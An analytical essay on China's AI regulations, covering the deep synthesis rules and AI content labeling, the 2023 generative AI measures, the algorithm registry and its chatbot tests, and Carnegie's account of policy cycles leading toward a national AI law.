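In January 2022, four weeks after signing the recommendation rules, the CAC published a draft regulation on "deep synthesis" (深度合成). The party's December 2020 outline had called for rules on "deepfakes" (深度伪造), a narrower-sounding term for realistic fake images and sounds made with deep learning. Sheehan traces the new name to a report by the technology company Tencent, and the episode is his main example of a company influencing a Chinese AI rule.

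### What the rules require

The final November 2022 version of the rules took effect on January 10, 2023. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, carries the English text as *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). The rules cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes that software generates or edits.

Article 6 bans anyone from using deep synthesis tools to endanger national security, harm "the image of the nation" or disturb the economic or social order. It also bans providers and users from making or spreading fake news with them. Providers, such as companies that run face-swap apps, must verify each user's real identity before letting them publish. Under Article 10, they must also review what users enter and what the tools produce, with software or by hand, and report illegal or "negative" material to the authorities.

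People whose faces or voices appear in the result get less protection. Article 14 requires providers to remind users to notify the person and obtain separate consent, but it does not require providers to check whether users asked. Article 15 requires a security assessment of any tool that generates or edits faces or voices, or that produces objects and scenes related to national security or the nation's image. Providers may carry out this assessment themselves.

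The rules provide for two kinds of label. Article 16 requires a technical mark that does not interfere with use on everything a service produces. Article 17 adds a conspicuous label where the content "might cause confusion or mislead the public," and lists chatbots that imitate people, synthetic voices, face swaps and realistic virtual scenes. Article 18 forbids anyone from removing or hiding either label.

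Regulators had softened some of this since the January draft. That draft, which DigiChina translated as *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), required a conspicuous label on everything in the listed categories, whether or not it might mislead anyone. It also set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which the final text replaced with a reference to other laws. The final text also dropped a requirement that providers stop transmitting unlabeled content until they had labeled it. This last change probably mattered little, because the 2021 recommendation rules already required platforms to label synthetic content before passing it on, as Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL) points out in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*. But the final version added both mentions of the nation's image.

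### Face Change Bro and Zao

"Deepfake" began as the username of someone on Reddit who, in late 2017, put the faces of female celebrities onto performers in pornographic films. The technology became widely known in China in February 2019, when a user called "Face Change Bro" (换脸哥) posted a clip from a 1994 television drama, *Legend of the Condor Heroes*, with the actress Athena Chu's face replaced by Yang Mi's. The clip went viral immediately, and people argued about copyright, actors' incomes and the ethics of AI. Within two days he had removed it and apologized, calling the outcry "a warning to all of us."

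A subcommittee of China's legislature was debating amendments to the civil code that spring. In April it announced a ban, which later became law, on violating a person's likeness rights by "using information technology fabrication." The subcommittee said "some ministries" had raised the issue and wanted the code to deal with face-swapping. Sheehan takes the two-month gap as a sign that the party-state follows online discussion closely and responds quickly. The timing does suggest that, but the legislature was already revising the code, and the ministries may have been worried before the video appeared. State media had first mentioned deepfakes in August 2018.

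Likeness rights protect the person whose face appears in a fake video but do little for viewers who believe the video is real. That problem became more pressing in August 2019, when an app called Zao let anyone swap faces. Within days it was the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. Critics warned about privacy and misinformation, and journalists asked the CAC's deputy director how the agency would regulate it.

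In November the CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued rules on online audiovisual services. The rules banned using deep learning to create or spread fake news and required conspicuous labels on "false audiovisual information." Sheehan thinks they were probably a "slapdash response" to Zao. He bases this on the timing and on an analysis the CAC reposted on its website, which praised the agency for "conforming to the urgent demands of the broad masses of people."

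The CAC's other work that year supports his view. The technical committee it had commissioned to study deepfakes only began asking companies for examples of the software in January 2020, two months after the rules came out. The rules were also vague about which applications they covered and what a conspicuous label should look like.

### Tencent's report

Tencent is best known for the messaging and payment app WeChat, but it also owns streaming services, a film studio and some of the world's most successful online games. It could use AI-generated media in all of these businesses, and it had reason to worry about regulators whose idea of the technology came from face-swap scandals.

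In May 2020 Tencent's policy think tank, Tencent Research Institute, published a report on the commercial prospects of AI-generated content. The researchers argued that it was "amateur and unscientific" to call all such content deepfakes, and that the word stigmatized the technology. They proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral term and described uses in entertainment, education and health care. They acknowledged dangers including fraud, misinformation and interference in elections, but concluded that deep synthesis "won't erode truth in society." They advised governments to be tolerant and not to rush into regulation.

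All this suited Tencent, but Sheehan thinks the researchers had a valid point about terminology. "Generative AI" was not yet used in policy discussions, and "deepfake" poorly describes software that composes music or restores old photographs.

His case for Tencent's influence starts with the term "deep synthesis," which had never appeared in Chinese state media before the report. It became somewhat more common over the next year and a half, though the Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" in December 2020. The CAC then put "deep synthesis" in the title of its draft, and the word "deepfake" does not occur in the regulation. The shared term is better evidence of influence than a shared idea would be, because two groups can easily decide independently that fake videos need labels but are much less likely to settle on the same unusual phrase.

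It is harder to say how the phrase got into the draft. In 2023 Sheehan wrote that Tencent "managed to introduce and popularize" the term while the policy was taking shape. In his 2024 paper he still credits companies with nudging regulators toward the term, but in the detailed account he calls the way it entered the drafting "a mystery." Tencent's government relations staff may have pushed for it, or the drafters may have picked it up once others were using it.

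According to the CAC's explanatory note, which DigiChina reprints in Chinese below the translation, the drafters first did research at companies, institutes and universities. They then held seminars on the structure and content of the rules, for which the note mentions only technical and legal experts from institutes and universities. So companies could talk to the drafters, but the note does not place them in the discussions of the text, and it names no company. The evidence on the delivery rider provision was stronger, because advisers told Sheehan what had prompted it. He reports no such testimony about the name "deep synthesis."

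Tencent's report may also have led to broader rules than the company wanted. Regulators had focused mostly on face swaps. To show how useful the technology could be, Tencent's researchers included many other kinds of generated media, and the CAC then adopted the term "deep synthesis" and a similarly broad definition. The regulation covers question-and-answer software, music generation and image enhancement, which are not usually called deepfakes. Sheehan suggests that the report may have contributed to a more far-reaching regulation, "if somewhat less severe," but adds that the CAC may have been planning to write a broad regulation anyway.

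The wording of the rules gives that second possibility some support. The 2019 audiovisual rules already applied to content made with "deep learning or virtual reality," in OCPL's summary, and the 2022 draft lists the same two technologies as its leading examples. At least that part of the definition seems to come from the CAC's own rules, issued six months before Tencent's report. The definition was later extended to text and still images, and Tencent's influence on that change is more plausible. Because of the extension, the rules formally covered ChatGPT when it came out.

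### American sources in the Chinese debate

Almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited research from the United States. The first, in *Science and Technology Daily* in August 2018, described a project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to identify fake videos. Later articles cited technical work at New York University, reports by American think tanks, and a fake video of Barack Obama that BuzzFeed made with the actor and director Jordan Peele. When *Beijing Youth Daily* covered the Face Change Bro affair, it cited a Carnegie video explainer, "How Should Countries Tackle Deepfakes?"

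Sheehan thinks this habit of borrowing gives Chinese regulators a real advantage, because they are willing to learn from a rival, and gives Americans a channel for engagement "and even influence." The CAC's explanatory note says the drafters studied problems and regulation in China and abroad, which supports the first point.

The evidence for influence is weaker. Journalists used American sources mainly to explain what deepfakes were and how to detect them, and Sheehan does not trace the labeling or consent requirements to any American proposal. The word and the first scandal both came from the United States, so a Chinese reporter writing in 2018 had few other sources. A Carnegie scholar would also readily notice when a newspaper cites Carnegie. One citation in a story about a television actress is weak evidence that the video reached a regulator.

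### Labeling since 2025

In March 2025, the CAC, the industry and police ministries and the broadcasting regulator issued detailed measures for carrying out the labeling requirements in Articles 16 and 17. The measures took effect on September 1. They cover "AI-generated synthetic content" and use the term "deep synthesis" only when referring to the older regulation.

AGORA's English text of the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) distinguishes explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit ones in a file's metadata. The implicit label records the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Users may ask for a copy without the explicit label if the company explains their obligations to them and keeps logs for at least six months. Anyone who posts AI-generated content has to declare it. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads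 and add their own notice, which is more tentative if it is based only on the user's declaration or the platform's suspicion. A mandatory national standard sets details such as the size of labels.

Companies' role in these measures is much better documented than Tencent's role in the 2022 rules. In a February 2026 article, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, the CAC official Yu Yonghe wrote that leading platforms had taken part in testing the system. Regulators had chosen metadata over digital watermarks, which are more robust, because many smaller platforms could not have implemented watermarks. For similar reasons, they did not require platforms to detect AI-generated content. A short clip can carry its warning as the Morse code for "AI."

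Yu reported that services such as Doubao and DeepSeek had labeled more than 150 billion items in the first four months, and social platforms had added notices to more than 220 million. These are the regulator's own preliminary figures, and they don't include how much went unlabeled, which is the most important number.

Enforcement began within three months. On November 25, 2025, the CAC announced warnings, correction orders and removals from app stores, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*. By February, regulators had penalized 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabeled content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). Many of those accounts had also invented news or impersonated public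 figures. A broader campaign against AI misuse had removed another 5.61 million items by September, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), but that total includes violent and vulgar material and content harmful to minors.

On April 28, 2026, the CAC also announced action against three ByteDance products: the video editor Jianying (CapCut), the virtual-character app Maoxiang (Catbox) and the image and video generator Jimeng (Dreamina). Jiang (2026) writes in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* that local officials summoned the operators, ordered them to fix their labeling and imposed "strict penalties" on the people responsible. Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details, so it is unclear whether the penalties had any significant effect on ByteDance.

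The volume of AI-generated material is growing much faster than any campaign can follow. People in China made more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). In early June 2026, Qian still found many obviously AI-generated videos without labels on the social network Rednote and on Tencent's WeChat. This was an informal check, but the technical problems behind missing labels are well known. Files easily lose their metadata as they move between apps, and OCPL cites commercial detectors that scored 91 percent on fully AI-generated images but only 55 percent where AI had altered part of a real one. Platforms also mistakenly flag human work, and some digital artists now livestream themselves working to prove that they made their art.

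Later that month, on June 14, the short-video platforms began requiring users to choose from six tags when uploading, one of which is for AI-generated content, and they do not distribute AI videos that lack the required label, according to *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (2026), a commentary on a state news site. The commentator calls this a move from punishing violations afterward to blocking them in advance. The tag requirement should catch people who forget or don't bother to label their videos, but someone who wants a fake video to pass as real can still choose a different tag, and the platform then has to rely on its detectors.

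## The 2023 generative AI rules and the algorithm registry

OpenAI did not accept registrations from China when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Logins were soon for sale anyway on the shopping site Taobao, according to Sun and Zeng's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*.

The CAC's new deep synthesis rules formally covered chatbots, but the agency decided it needed another regulation for almost the same applications. Besides the limits of labels and the gap for offline services, Sheehan gives a broader reason. Large language models were becoming general-purpose tools, so rules aimed at one kind of abuse could not keep up with how people used them. The new draft also put more emphasis on training data. It seems to have come from the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, while the bureau in charge of internet law had apparently drafted the two earlier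 regulations.

The CAC published the draft on April 11, 2023, and took comments until May 10. The final version, called interim measures, is dated July 10 and took effect on August 15. The CAC posted it on July 13, three days after Sheehan published his overview of China's AI rules. His paper therefore describes the draft, with a note that the final version is "significantly less restrictive."

### What changed between April and July

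The draft's most demanding provisions concerned the accuracy of training data and output. Article 7, as translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), required providers to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. Article 4 required whatever the model generated to be "true and accurate." No developer could have complied, because companies train these models on text from millions of websites, too much for anyone to check line by line, and even a model trained on accurate text sometimes generates false statements.

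The final text requires providers to "take effective measures to improve" the quality of their training data, and to work on the accuracy and reliability of the output. Sun and Zeng describe this as a change from a duty of outcome to a duty of conduct. If a chatbot gave the wrong year for the fall of the Ming dynasty, the error itself would have been a violation under the draft, but under the final text the company violates the rule only if it has not made a serious effort to prevent such errors.

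The draft said that generated content must reflect "Socialist Core Values" and listed forbidden material, from subversion of state power to anything that might upset the economic or social order. The final text keeps this duty and extends it to users. The draft also required content to be true, which conflicted with the political requirement, since an accurate answer about the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 could not have been politically acceptable. Regulators relaxed the truth requirement in the final text.

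| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI products, and offering services to the public in mainland China | Services to the public in mainland China, including those from abroad; research and in-house use exempt |
| Training data | Must be true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve quality |
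| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must work to increase accuracy, reliability and transparency |
| Political content | Must reflect Socialist Core Values | Same duty, now also for users |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months by retraining or similar methods | Stop, remove and report it; no three-month deadline |
| User data | No profiling based on what users enter | No such ban |
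| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every public service, before launch | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people |
| Inspections | Describe training data, annotation and algorithms | Explain them and give inspectors technical and data support |
| Penalties | Suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension; no mention of fines |

Most of these changes helped companies. The exemption for research and in-house use let a bank or a university run a model internally without following the measures. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* notes that news, publishing and film were left to separate rules, which could be stricter. Dropping the ban on profiling was a concession to companies at users' expense. New articles promised equal emphasis on development and security and encouraged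 work on chips, shared computing power and public training data.

The final text narrowed the duty to complete a security assessment and filing, which Article 6 of the draft had required of every public service. Sun and Zeng instead see this duty as a new burden that balanced the lighter penalties. Their case is stronger on inspections, where they read the final article as obliging companies to hand over actual training data and algorithms, while the draft had required only descriptions. The opening article also became a little stricter. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* shows that the final text added national security and the public interest to the draft's stated purpose, which was the healthy development and standardized use of generative AI.

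Providers also remained responsible for the content their models generate. The final text classifies them as "producers of online information content," a category from the CAC's 2019 content rules. A provider and a user may divide their duties in a service agreement, but the provider cannot shift all of its liability onto the user. Sun and Zeng point out that the 2019 category fits badly because each answer is a response to a user's prompt. They expected the limits of this responsibility to become clear only after a CAC investigation.

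### Who asked for the changes

China's AI policy community pushed back against the draft to a degree that a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper calls unprecedented. Scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific amendments. Zhang Linghan, a law professor whom Sheehan had singled out in 2023 as a notable voice on AI rules, welcomed the final version in an article. Its title included the statement, also common in party circles, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

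The Carnegie paper also reports that big technology companies, particularly Baidu, "quietly lobbied" for similar changes. Baidu had an obvious interest because it had released an invitation-only version of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, a month before the draft came out. However, the paper's only source for the lobbying is a news report on Ernie Bot's launch, which predates the draft. Sun and Zeng write that Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk gave feedback, along with research institutes linked to the industry ministry and other authorities. They say only that several changes "appear attributable" to this input.

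The final text adopted many of the suggestions, but it's unclear whose mattered. Almost every critic must have objected to the demand for perfectly true training data, which was plainly unworkable. According to Sun and Zeng, the CAC approved a final version internally on May 23, 13 days after comments closed. Either it had quickly accepted objections that scholars and companies had been raising since April, or some of the softening came in the following seven weeks, when other agencies still had to sign. In the second case, those agencies would deserve more of the credit.

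The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies signed the *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023). The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, is listed second, after the CAC and ahead of the ministries of education, science and technology, industry, and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. The Carnegie paper treats this position as a sign of the NDRC's rise, because signature order is one measure of an agency's influence in China and affects its budget and its officials' careers.

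The order of the signatories is weak evidence of their influence over AI, because it looks like standard protocol. Guiding opinions on algorithms from September 2021 listed the same four ministries and the broadcasting regulator in the same order, and the State Council's list of its departments puts the NDRC ahead of them. The order also puts the education ministry ahead of the industry ministry, which is unlikely to reflect their relative influence. The fact that the NDRC signed at all is more telling, because it had signed neither of the two earlier regulations and this one had just gained several articles promoting the industry. Sun and Zeng conclude that the CAC became less prominent and that other agencies would take charge of promoting AI. But the CAC kept control of the filings a chatbot needs before it can open to the public.

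Sheehan promised a third paper on these debates, covering the workshops, academic articles and corporate lobbying, but it does not seem to have appeared. The few paragraphs in the 2025 Carnegie paper are the nearest substitute, but they lack the kind of interviews with drafting advisers that supported his account of the delivery riders. As a result, he has traced the origins of the regulation that matters most for chatbots in the least detail.

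### Where the registry came from

The algorithm registry began as a minor provision of the 2021 recommendation rules. Sheehan calls it the most consequential feature of the first two regulations, although few people commented on it at the time.

China has long required people and companies to register things with the state, including construction projects, published books and the color of a car. This process is called *bei'an* (备案), usually translated as "filing" or "registration." A filing is supposed to create a record rather than grant permission, as a license does. When the internet arrived, the forerunner of the industry ministry set up a registry of noncommercial websites, and the CAC added one for blockchain services in 2019. A registry for algorithms was a natural next step but not inevitable. Mobile apps, for example, had no formal registry until August 2023.

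The earliest public proposal for an algorithm registry that Sheehan found dates from 2016, after the death of a student who had found a bogus cancer treatment through an advertisement on Baidu. At a forum on the scandal, the legal scholar Liu Deliang called for a registry that would include Baidu's search engine. He argued that without one, neither regulators nor the public could tell whether the company had tampered with search results for money. In 2019 he told the newspaper *Legal Daily* that companies should have to disclose their algorithms so that society could oversee them.

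Sheehan also suggests a foreign source for the registry. An expert the CAC consulted on the recommendation rules pointed to New York City's new directory of algorithms used by city agencies, which the mayor had ordered. One entry describes a model that assesses teachers by comparing their pupils' results with predictions based on the pupils' earlier results, disabilities and economic disadvantages. The Chinese registry's public entries look much like New York's, with a short account of what an algorithm is for, how it works and sometimes what data it learned from.

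Of the two, only the New York directory has a known link to the drafting, and the evidence for it is a single expert's remark. There is no evidence that the drafters had read Liu. They may have thought of the registry themselves, since officials were used to filing systems. New York's directory discloses the algorithms the government uses so that citizens can check on the government, while the CAC's registry covers companies' algorithms and gives the state far more information than it gives citizens. Sheehan sees the same pattern throughout Chinese data and AI rules, which protect people from companies but not from the party-state.

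### What companies disclose

The 2021 rules apply to algorithms with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization." Providers must file within ten working days of starting a service. They have to submit only the algorithm's name and type, the form of service, where the company uses it, and a self-assessment report. The CAC published the first batch of entries in August 2022, with brief nontechnical descriptions added. The entries ranged from search filters to apps that recommend parenting tips, partly because companies were unsure what the rules covered.

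The CAC withholds most of what it collects, citing trade secrets. Sheehan says the published information alone would tell the agency almost nothing about the algorithms. He worked out some of the rest from a user manual that the agency had posted on the registry's website, with screenshots of the form. Companies must say whether their input data contains biometric features or personal identity information. They must list every open-source and self-built dataset used for training and upload a security self-assessment. The manual does not explain what the assessment should contain, and Sheehan thinks companies probably follow a 2018 CAC document on internet services that can influence public opinion.

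Chatbots now need a "dual filing," as lawyers at Fangda Partners describe it in *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Providers file the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office. A purely traditional recommendation system needs only the algorithm filing.

The second filing requires much more. According to *China's AI Policies*, a draft report by Jernite, Chen and colleagues that covers the rules up to May 2026, developers must disclose the model's size and architecture and how it retrieves and generates text. They must document where the training data came from, show that it is legal, explain how they filtered it, and give the ratio of domestic to foreign data. They must also test the model on a standardized set of sensitive prompts.

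### How a filing became a license

The April draft would have required the security assessment and filing before launch. The final measures, as Sheehan reads them, only told providers to meet their existing obligations, and the 2021 rules let a company file after its service had started. Regulators got the stricter arrangement anyway by refusing to accept a filing until they were satisfied with the model. Sheehan concludes that they were treating registration "more like a licensing regime."

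At first, companies and officials decided through informal exchanges whether a model was safe enough. By September 4, 2023, less than three weeks after the measures took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and "received approval" to offer their services to the public, a step that simple record-keeping would not require.

Filing also takes a long time for what is nominally an entry in a register, which suggests that it involves more than that. In February 2026, Beijing officials announced as good news for companies that one-on-one guidance had reduced the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

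Apple has waited much longer. Chinese regulators approved its set of AI features, Apple Intelligence, in July 2026 (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). Alibaba's models were cleared for use in it in October, but the features had still not reached users in mainland China nearly two years after their launch elsewhere (Tate, 2026, *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*). Regulators may not be responsible for the whole delay, since Apple was also reportedly arranging partnerships with Baidu and Alibaba.

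This method gives officials wide discretion. They do not have to reject a model or defend a decision, because a filing they have not accepted is merely incomplete. Companies have to guess what would satisfy officials, though a written test reduces the guesswork.

### The test for chatbots

In October 2023, TC260, the standards committee under the CAC's authority, published a draft standard with tests that a generative AI model had to pass before registration. Objectionable material had to make up less than 4 percent of each training dataset. More than 90 percent of the model's answers to sensitive prompts, on subjects such as ideology, politics, race and gender, had to be acceptable.

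Suppose a company trains a chatbot on ten datasets of 100,000 documents each. In nine of them, 1 percent of the documents are objectionable, and in the tenth, a collection of forum posts, 6 percent are. Overall, 1.5 percent of the documents are objectionable, which is well under the limit, but the model still fails because the standard applies to each dataset separately. The company has to drop the forum posts or clean them until fewer than 4,000 objectionable documents remain.

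The company then tests the finished model with 1,000 sensitive prompts, and at least 901 answers must be acceptable. The easiest way to pass would be to refuse every question that mentions politics, since a refusal contains nothing forbidden. The draft standard therefore also limited the share of sensitive prompts that a model could decline to answer.

In six months, regulators had moved from demanding perfection in the April draft to accepting in the standard that a model will sometimes fail. The Carnegie paper suggests that officials could accept this because a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden remark about Taiwan reaches one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions. Officials have not said this themselves, but the paper's conjecture fits a pass mark that would allow tens of thousands of bad answers from a popular service.

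TC260 issued the final requirements at the end of February 2024 with the same two pass marks, and a national standard based on them took effect on November 1, 2025. According to the Carnegie paper, the requirements are highly burdensome but gave developers a clearer way to comply. In addition to companies' own testing, specialized CAC teams have audited models, looking mainly at how often the models answered politically sensitive questions appropriately.

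### How many services have registered

The number of registered services has grown quickly. Cui (2025), in the state newspaper *China Daily*, gives the totals from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) for the first two years, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the third year's. The latest figures come from the CAC's November 20 notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

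| Up to | Generative AI services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | no figure |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The left-hand column counts services that completed the full national filing. The other column counts apps that use someone else's filed model, for instance through a programming interface. These need only a simpler registration with a local CAC office. All of them must display the name and number of the filed model they use. In September and October 2026, 133 services completed the national filing, including three that run on phones and one that imitates a human companion.

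The Carnegie paper takes the acceleration in 2024 as a sign that the party-state had become confident it could control what the models say. That may be right, but the totals would also have risen if officials had stayed as strict as before and many more companies had applied. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how many companies applied, how many gave up and how long they waited, but the announced totals include only those that succeeded.

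### Whether this is safety regulation

Because the test focuses so heavily on politics, a critic could say that China has built a licensing system for speech in the name of safety. The Carnegie paper makes a similar point about the recommendation and deep synthesis rules, which it says the party-state built mainly to control information rather than to address the safety and ethical questions then gaining attention in the West. The 2023 measures built on those rules. A model could give acceptable answers about Taiwan 95 percent of the time, but that score would not measure whether it could help someone attack a power grid. TC260 has since published a broader risk framework that includes such dangers, but the pass marks in the chatbot test still concern content.

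The objection is largely correct about the test's purpose, but it leaves out some of the related rules. The April draft also covered discrimination, trade secrets, stolen personal data and users' excessive reliance on chatbots. A European regulator would recognize these concerns.

Sheehan's argument that other governments can study China's regulatory tools while rejecting their content is a partial answer. The chatbot test, which was introduced after he made this argument, is a good example. A regulator elsewhere could keep the format of a question bank, sampling and a pass mark, but replace the questions about ideology with questions about making a pathogen.

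The pass mark would have to be stricter, however. A 10 percent failure rate is tolerable when each failure is one awkward answer to one user. If a failure gives someone usable instructions for making a weapon, a single one may be too many, and passing a test of 1,000 prompts would give little assurance about the next million. Other governments can copy the test, but they can't check whether models that passed it behaved better afterward than models that failed, because the CAC keeps companies' self-assessments private.

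## Carnegie's account of policy cycles, tested on later rules

Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan treat the softening of the generative AI rules in 2023 as part of a larger policy cycle. In a July 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, which also describes the lobbying over those rules, they argue that Beijing relaxes its control of AI when it thinks China is technologically behind, because it then wants companies to grow, and tightens control when it thinks China is strong. Unlike the policy funnel, which describes how a single rule forms, the cycle is a claim about when strict rules come, so it can be tested against later events.

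### Four eras

Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods. The economic figures in the table are theirs.

| Era | Leading agency | Signature policies | Economic figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Ministry of Science and Technology | National AI development plan | Growth of about 6.5% a year |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | CAC | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 |
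| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Generative AI measures and the standard for testing chatbots | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 |
| Crossroads, from early 2025 | "TBD" | Labeling measures for AI-generated content | Venture capital for AI startups down almost 50% in a year |

During the Go-Go Era, officials saw AI as a set of separate applications, such as speech recognition and facial recognition cameras, and believed China had to catch up in them. Investment grew rapidly, and Chinese startups' share of global AI equity funding rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, when American startups received 38 percent. Provinces and cities used subsidies and research parks to compete for companies, and the CAC played only a marginal role.

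By 2020, Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the party believed the country had caught up with or even passed the United States in key areas of AI. Singer and Sheehan think this confidence made the Crackdown Era possible. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and the government wrecked the for-profit tutoring industry with little hesitation.

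The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence. A month earlier, the United States had restricted exports of the advanced chips used to train large models. Stockpiles and redesigned Nvidia chips later weakened the effect of the restrictions, but at the time it seemed they might threaten the industry's survival. Protests against the COVID lockdowns added to the pressure for an economic recovery. The CAC softened its draft rules on generative AI. The NDRC, the state's economic planner, gained influence over AI policy and promoted a procedure for assessing how new regulations would affect the economy and business sentiment.

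### Why DeepSeek broke the pattern

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a startup connected to a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, a model that performed about as well as the most advanced American ones. China's leaders regained their confidence, and the earlier pattern suggested they would then tighten control. But the economy was still weak. Investors were holding back, local governments were deep in debt, and companies had trouble buying high-end chips. Singer and Sheehan write that confidence and growth had moved in opposite directions for the first time since 2017.

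Singer and Sheehan found signs of both tightening and restraint. Provincial officials in Zhejiang reportedly screened investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's leaders and told headhunters to leave its staff alone, and some employees reportedly gave up their passports. The CAC finished its labeling measures and planned a digital identity system that would give companies less data about users and the government more. But the "AI+" initiative promoted AI adoption across the whole economy. They call it a "policy meme" because it assigned no tasks to particular ministries, but local officials responded anyway. Liaoning Province promised an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Free models like DeepSeek's made such plans cheaper, since a province could adapt one instead of training its own.

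In the paper, Singer and Sheehan cautiously predicted that the government could move toward stronger control, especially if the economy improved, and that companies would become more reluctant to depart from the party's unspoken preferences. They expected early signs within the next few months. The forecast is a reasonable reading of mixed evidence, but it's hard to see what would have refuted it, since they could have attributed strict rules to confidence and lenient ones to the weak economy.

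### Confidence explains more than growth

The account rests on only four eras, and Singer and Sheehan drew the boundaries already knowing what the regulators had done. Their figures also cast doubt on the claim that confidence and growth moved together until 2025. In the Go-Go Era, the economy grew by about 6.5 percent a year while officials believed China was behind in AI. The crackdown began in 2020, when growth fell to 2.3 percent. Growth rebounded to 8.4 percent in 2021, but the average for the two years was about 5.3 percent, less than before the crackdown.

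The two factors had already diverged in 2017, when the economy was healthy but technological confidence was low, and the government left the industry alone. That weakens the paper's account of growth but supports its account of confidence, which matches the policy in all three completed eras. The confidence account also has some independent support. Years before the 2021 rules, and before anyone had divided the policy into eras, Creemers's Chinese contacts had predicted that regulation would wait until the platforms were strong.

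The dates fit this account less well. The labeling measures are the signature policy of the Crossroads Era, but the CAC had published a draft in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1. Officials need many months to write a regulation, so a strict rule may reflect the mood when they started writing it. Nobody outside the leadership can observe leaders' confidence directly either, so Singer and Sheehan infer it from market shares, research output and public gestures, such as inviting AI entrepreneurs to party meetings.

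### The national AI law

Under the slowest timetable Sheehan gave in 2023, a national law combining the separate AI regulations would have been through its revisions by mid-2026, but that did not happen. By 2025, Singer and Sheehan were reporting that China had delayed the law during its push for growth and was amending its existing rules piece by piece. That fall, for example, the government sent the legislature a proposal to add AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law, according to CGTN's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025).

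Legal scholars began drafting AI laws of their own before the government published one. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) discussed one expert proposal in August 2023. In April 2026 a group at Nanjing University became the third to publish a draft, after scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organization, describes the Nanjing text as a 13-page "basic law" that states principles and leaves the detail to later regulations. The two earlier drafts are around 30 pages each. Also in April 2026, two articles in state media argued against any unified law for now, on the grounds that a statute would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. One said conditions were "not ripe" and the other called a unified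 law "not advisable."

The government's language became firmer in May 2026. In its work plan for the year, it promised to "accelerate comprehensive legislation for the sound development of AI," whereas in the 2025 plan it had mentioned only promoting legislative work. Phoebe Zhang, in *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean*, calls this the first official confirmation that a comprehensive law was under way. The legislature was less definite in its own plan, which Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes. It told the relevant bodies to continue research and drafting, and said any review would depend on circumstances.

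Officials have since kept promising to speed up AI legislation. The NDRC said on July 31 that it would accelerate work on the AI Law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On November 3 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head there, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which added that China still had no national law devoted to AI. On November 6 the legislature's standing committee passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities and ratified an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

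Sheehan's timing was therefore wrong, though he may still be right that the AI rules will lead to a national law. The internet rules he used as a precedent took well over a decade to lead to the Cybersecurity Law, and an AI law was probably less urgent because the CAC could issue a new regulation whenever it found a gap.

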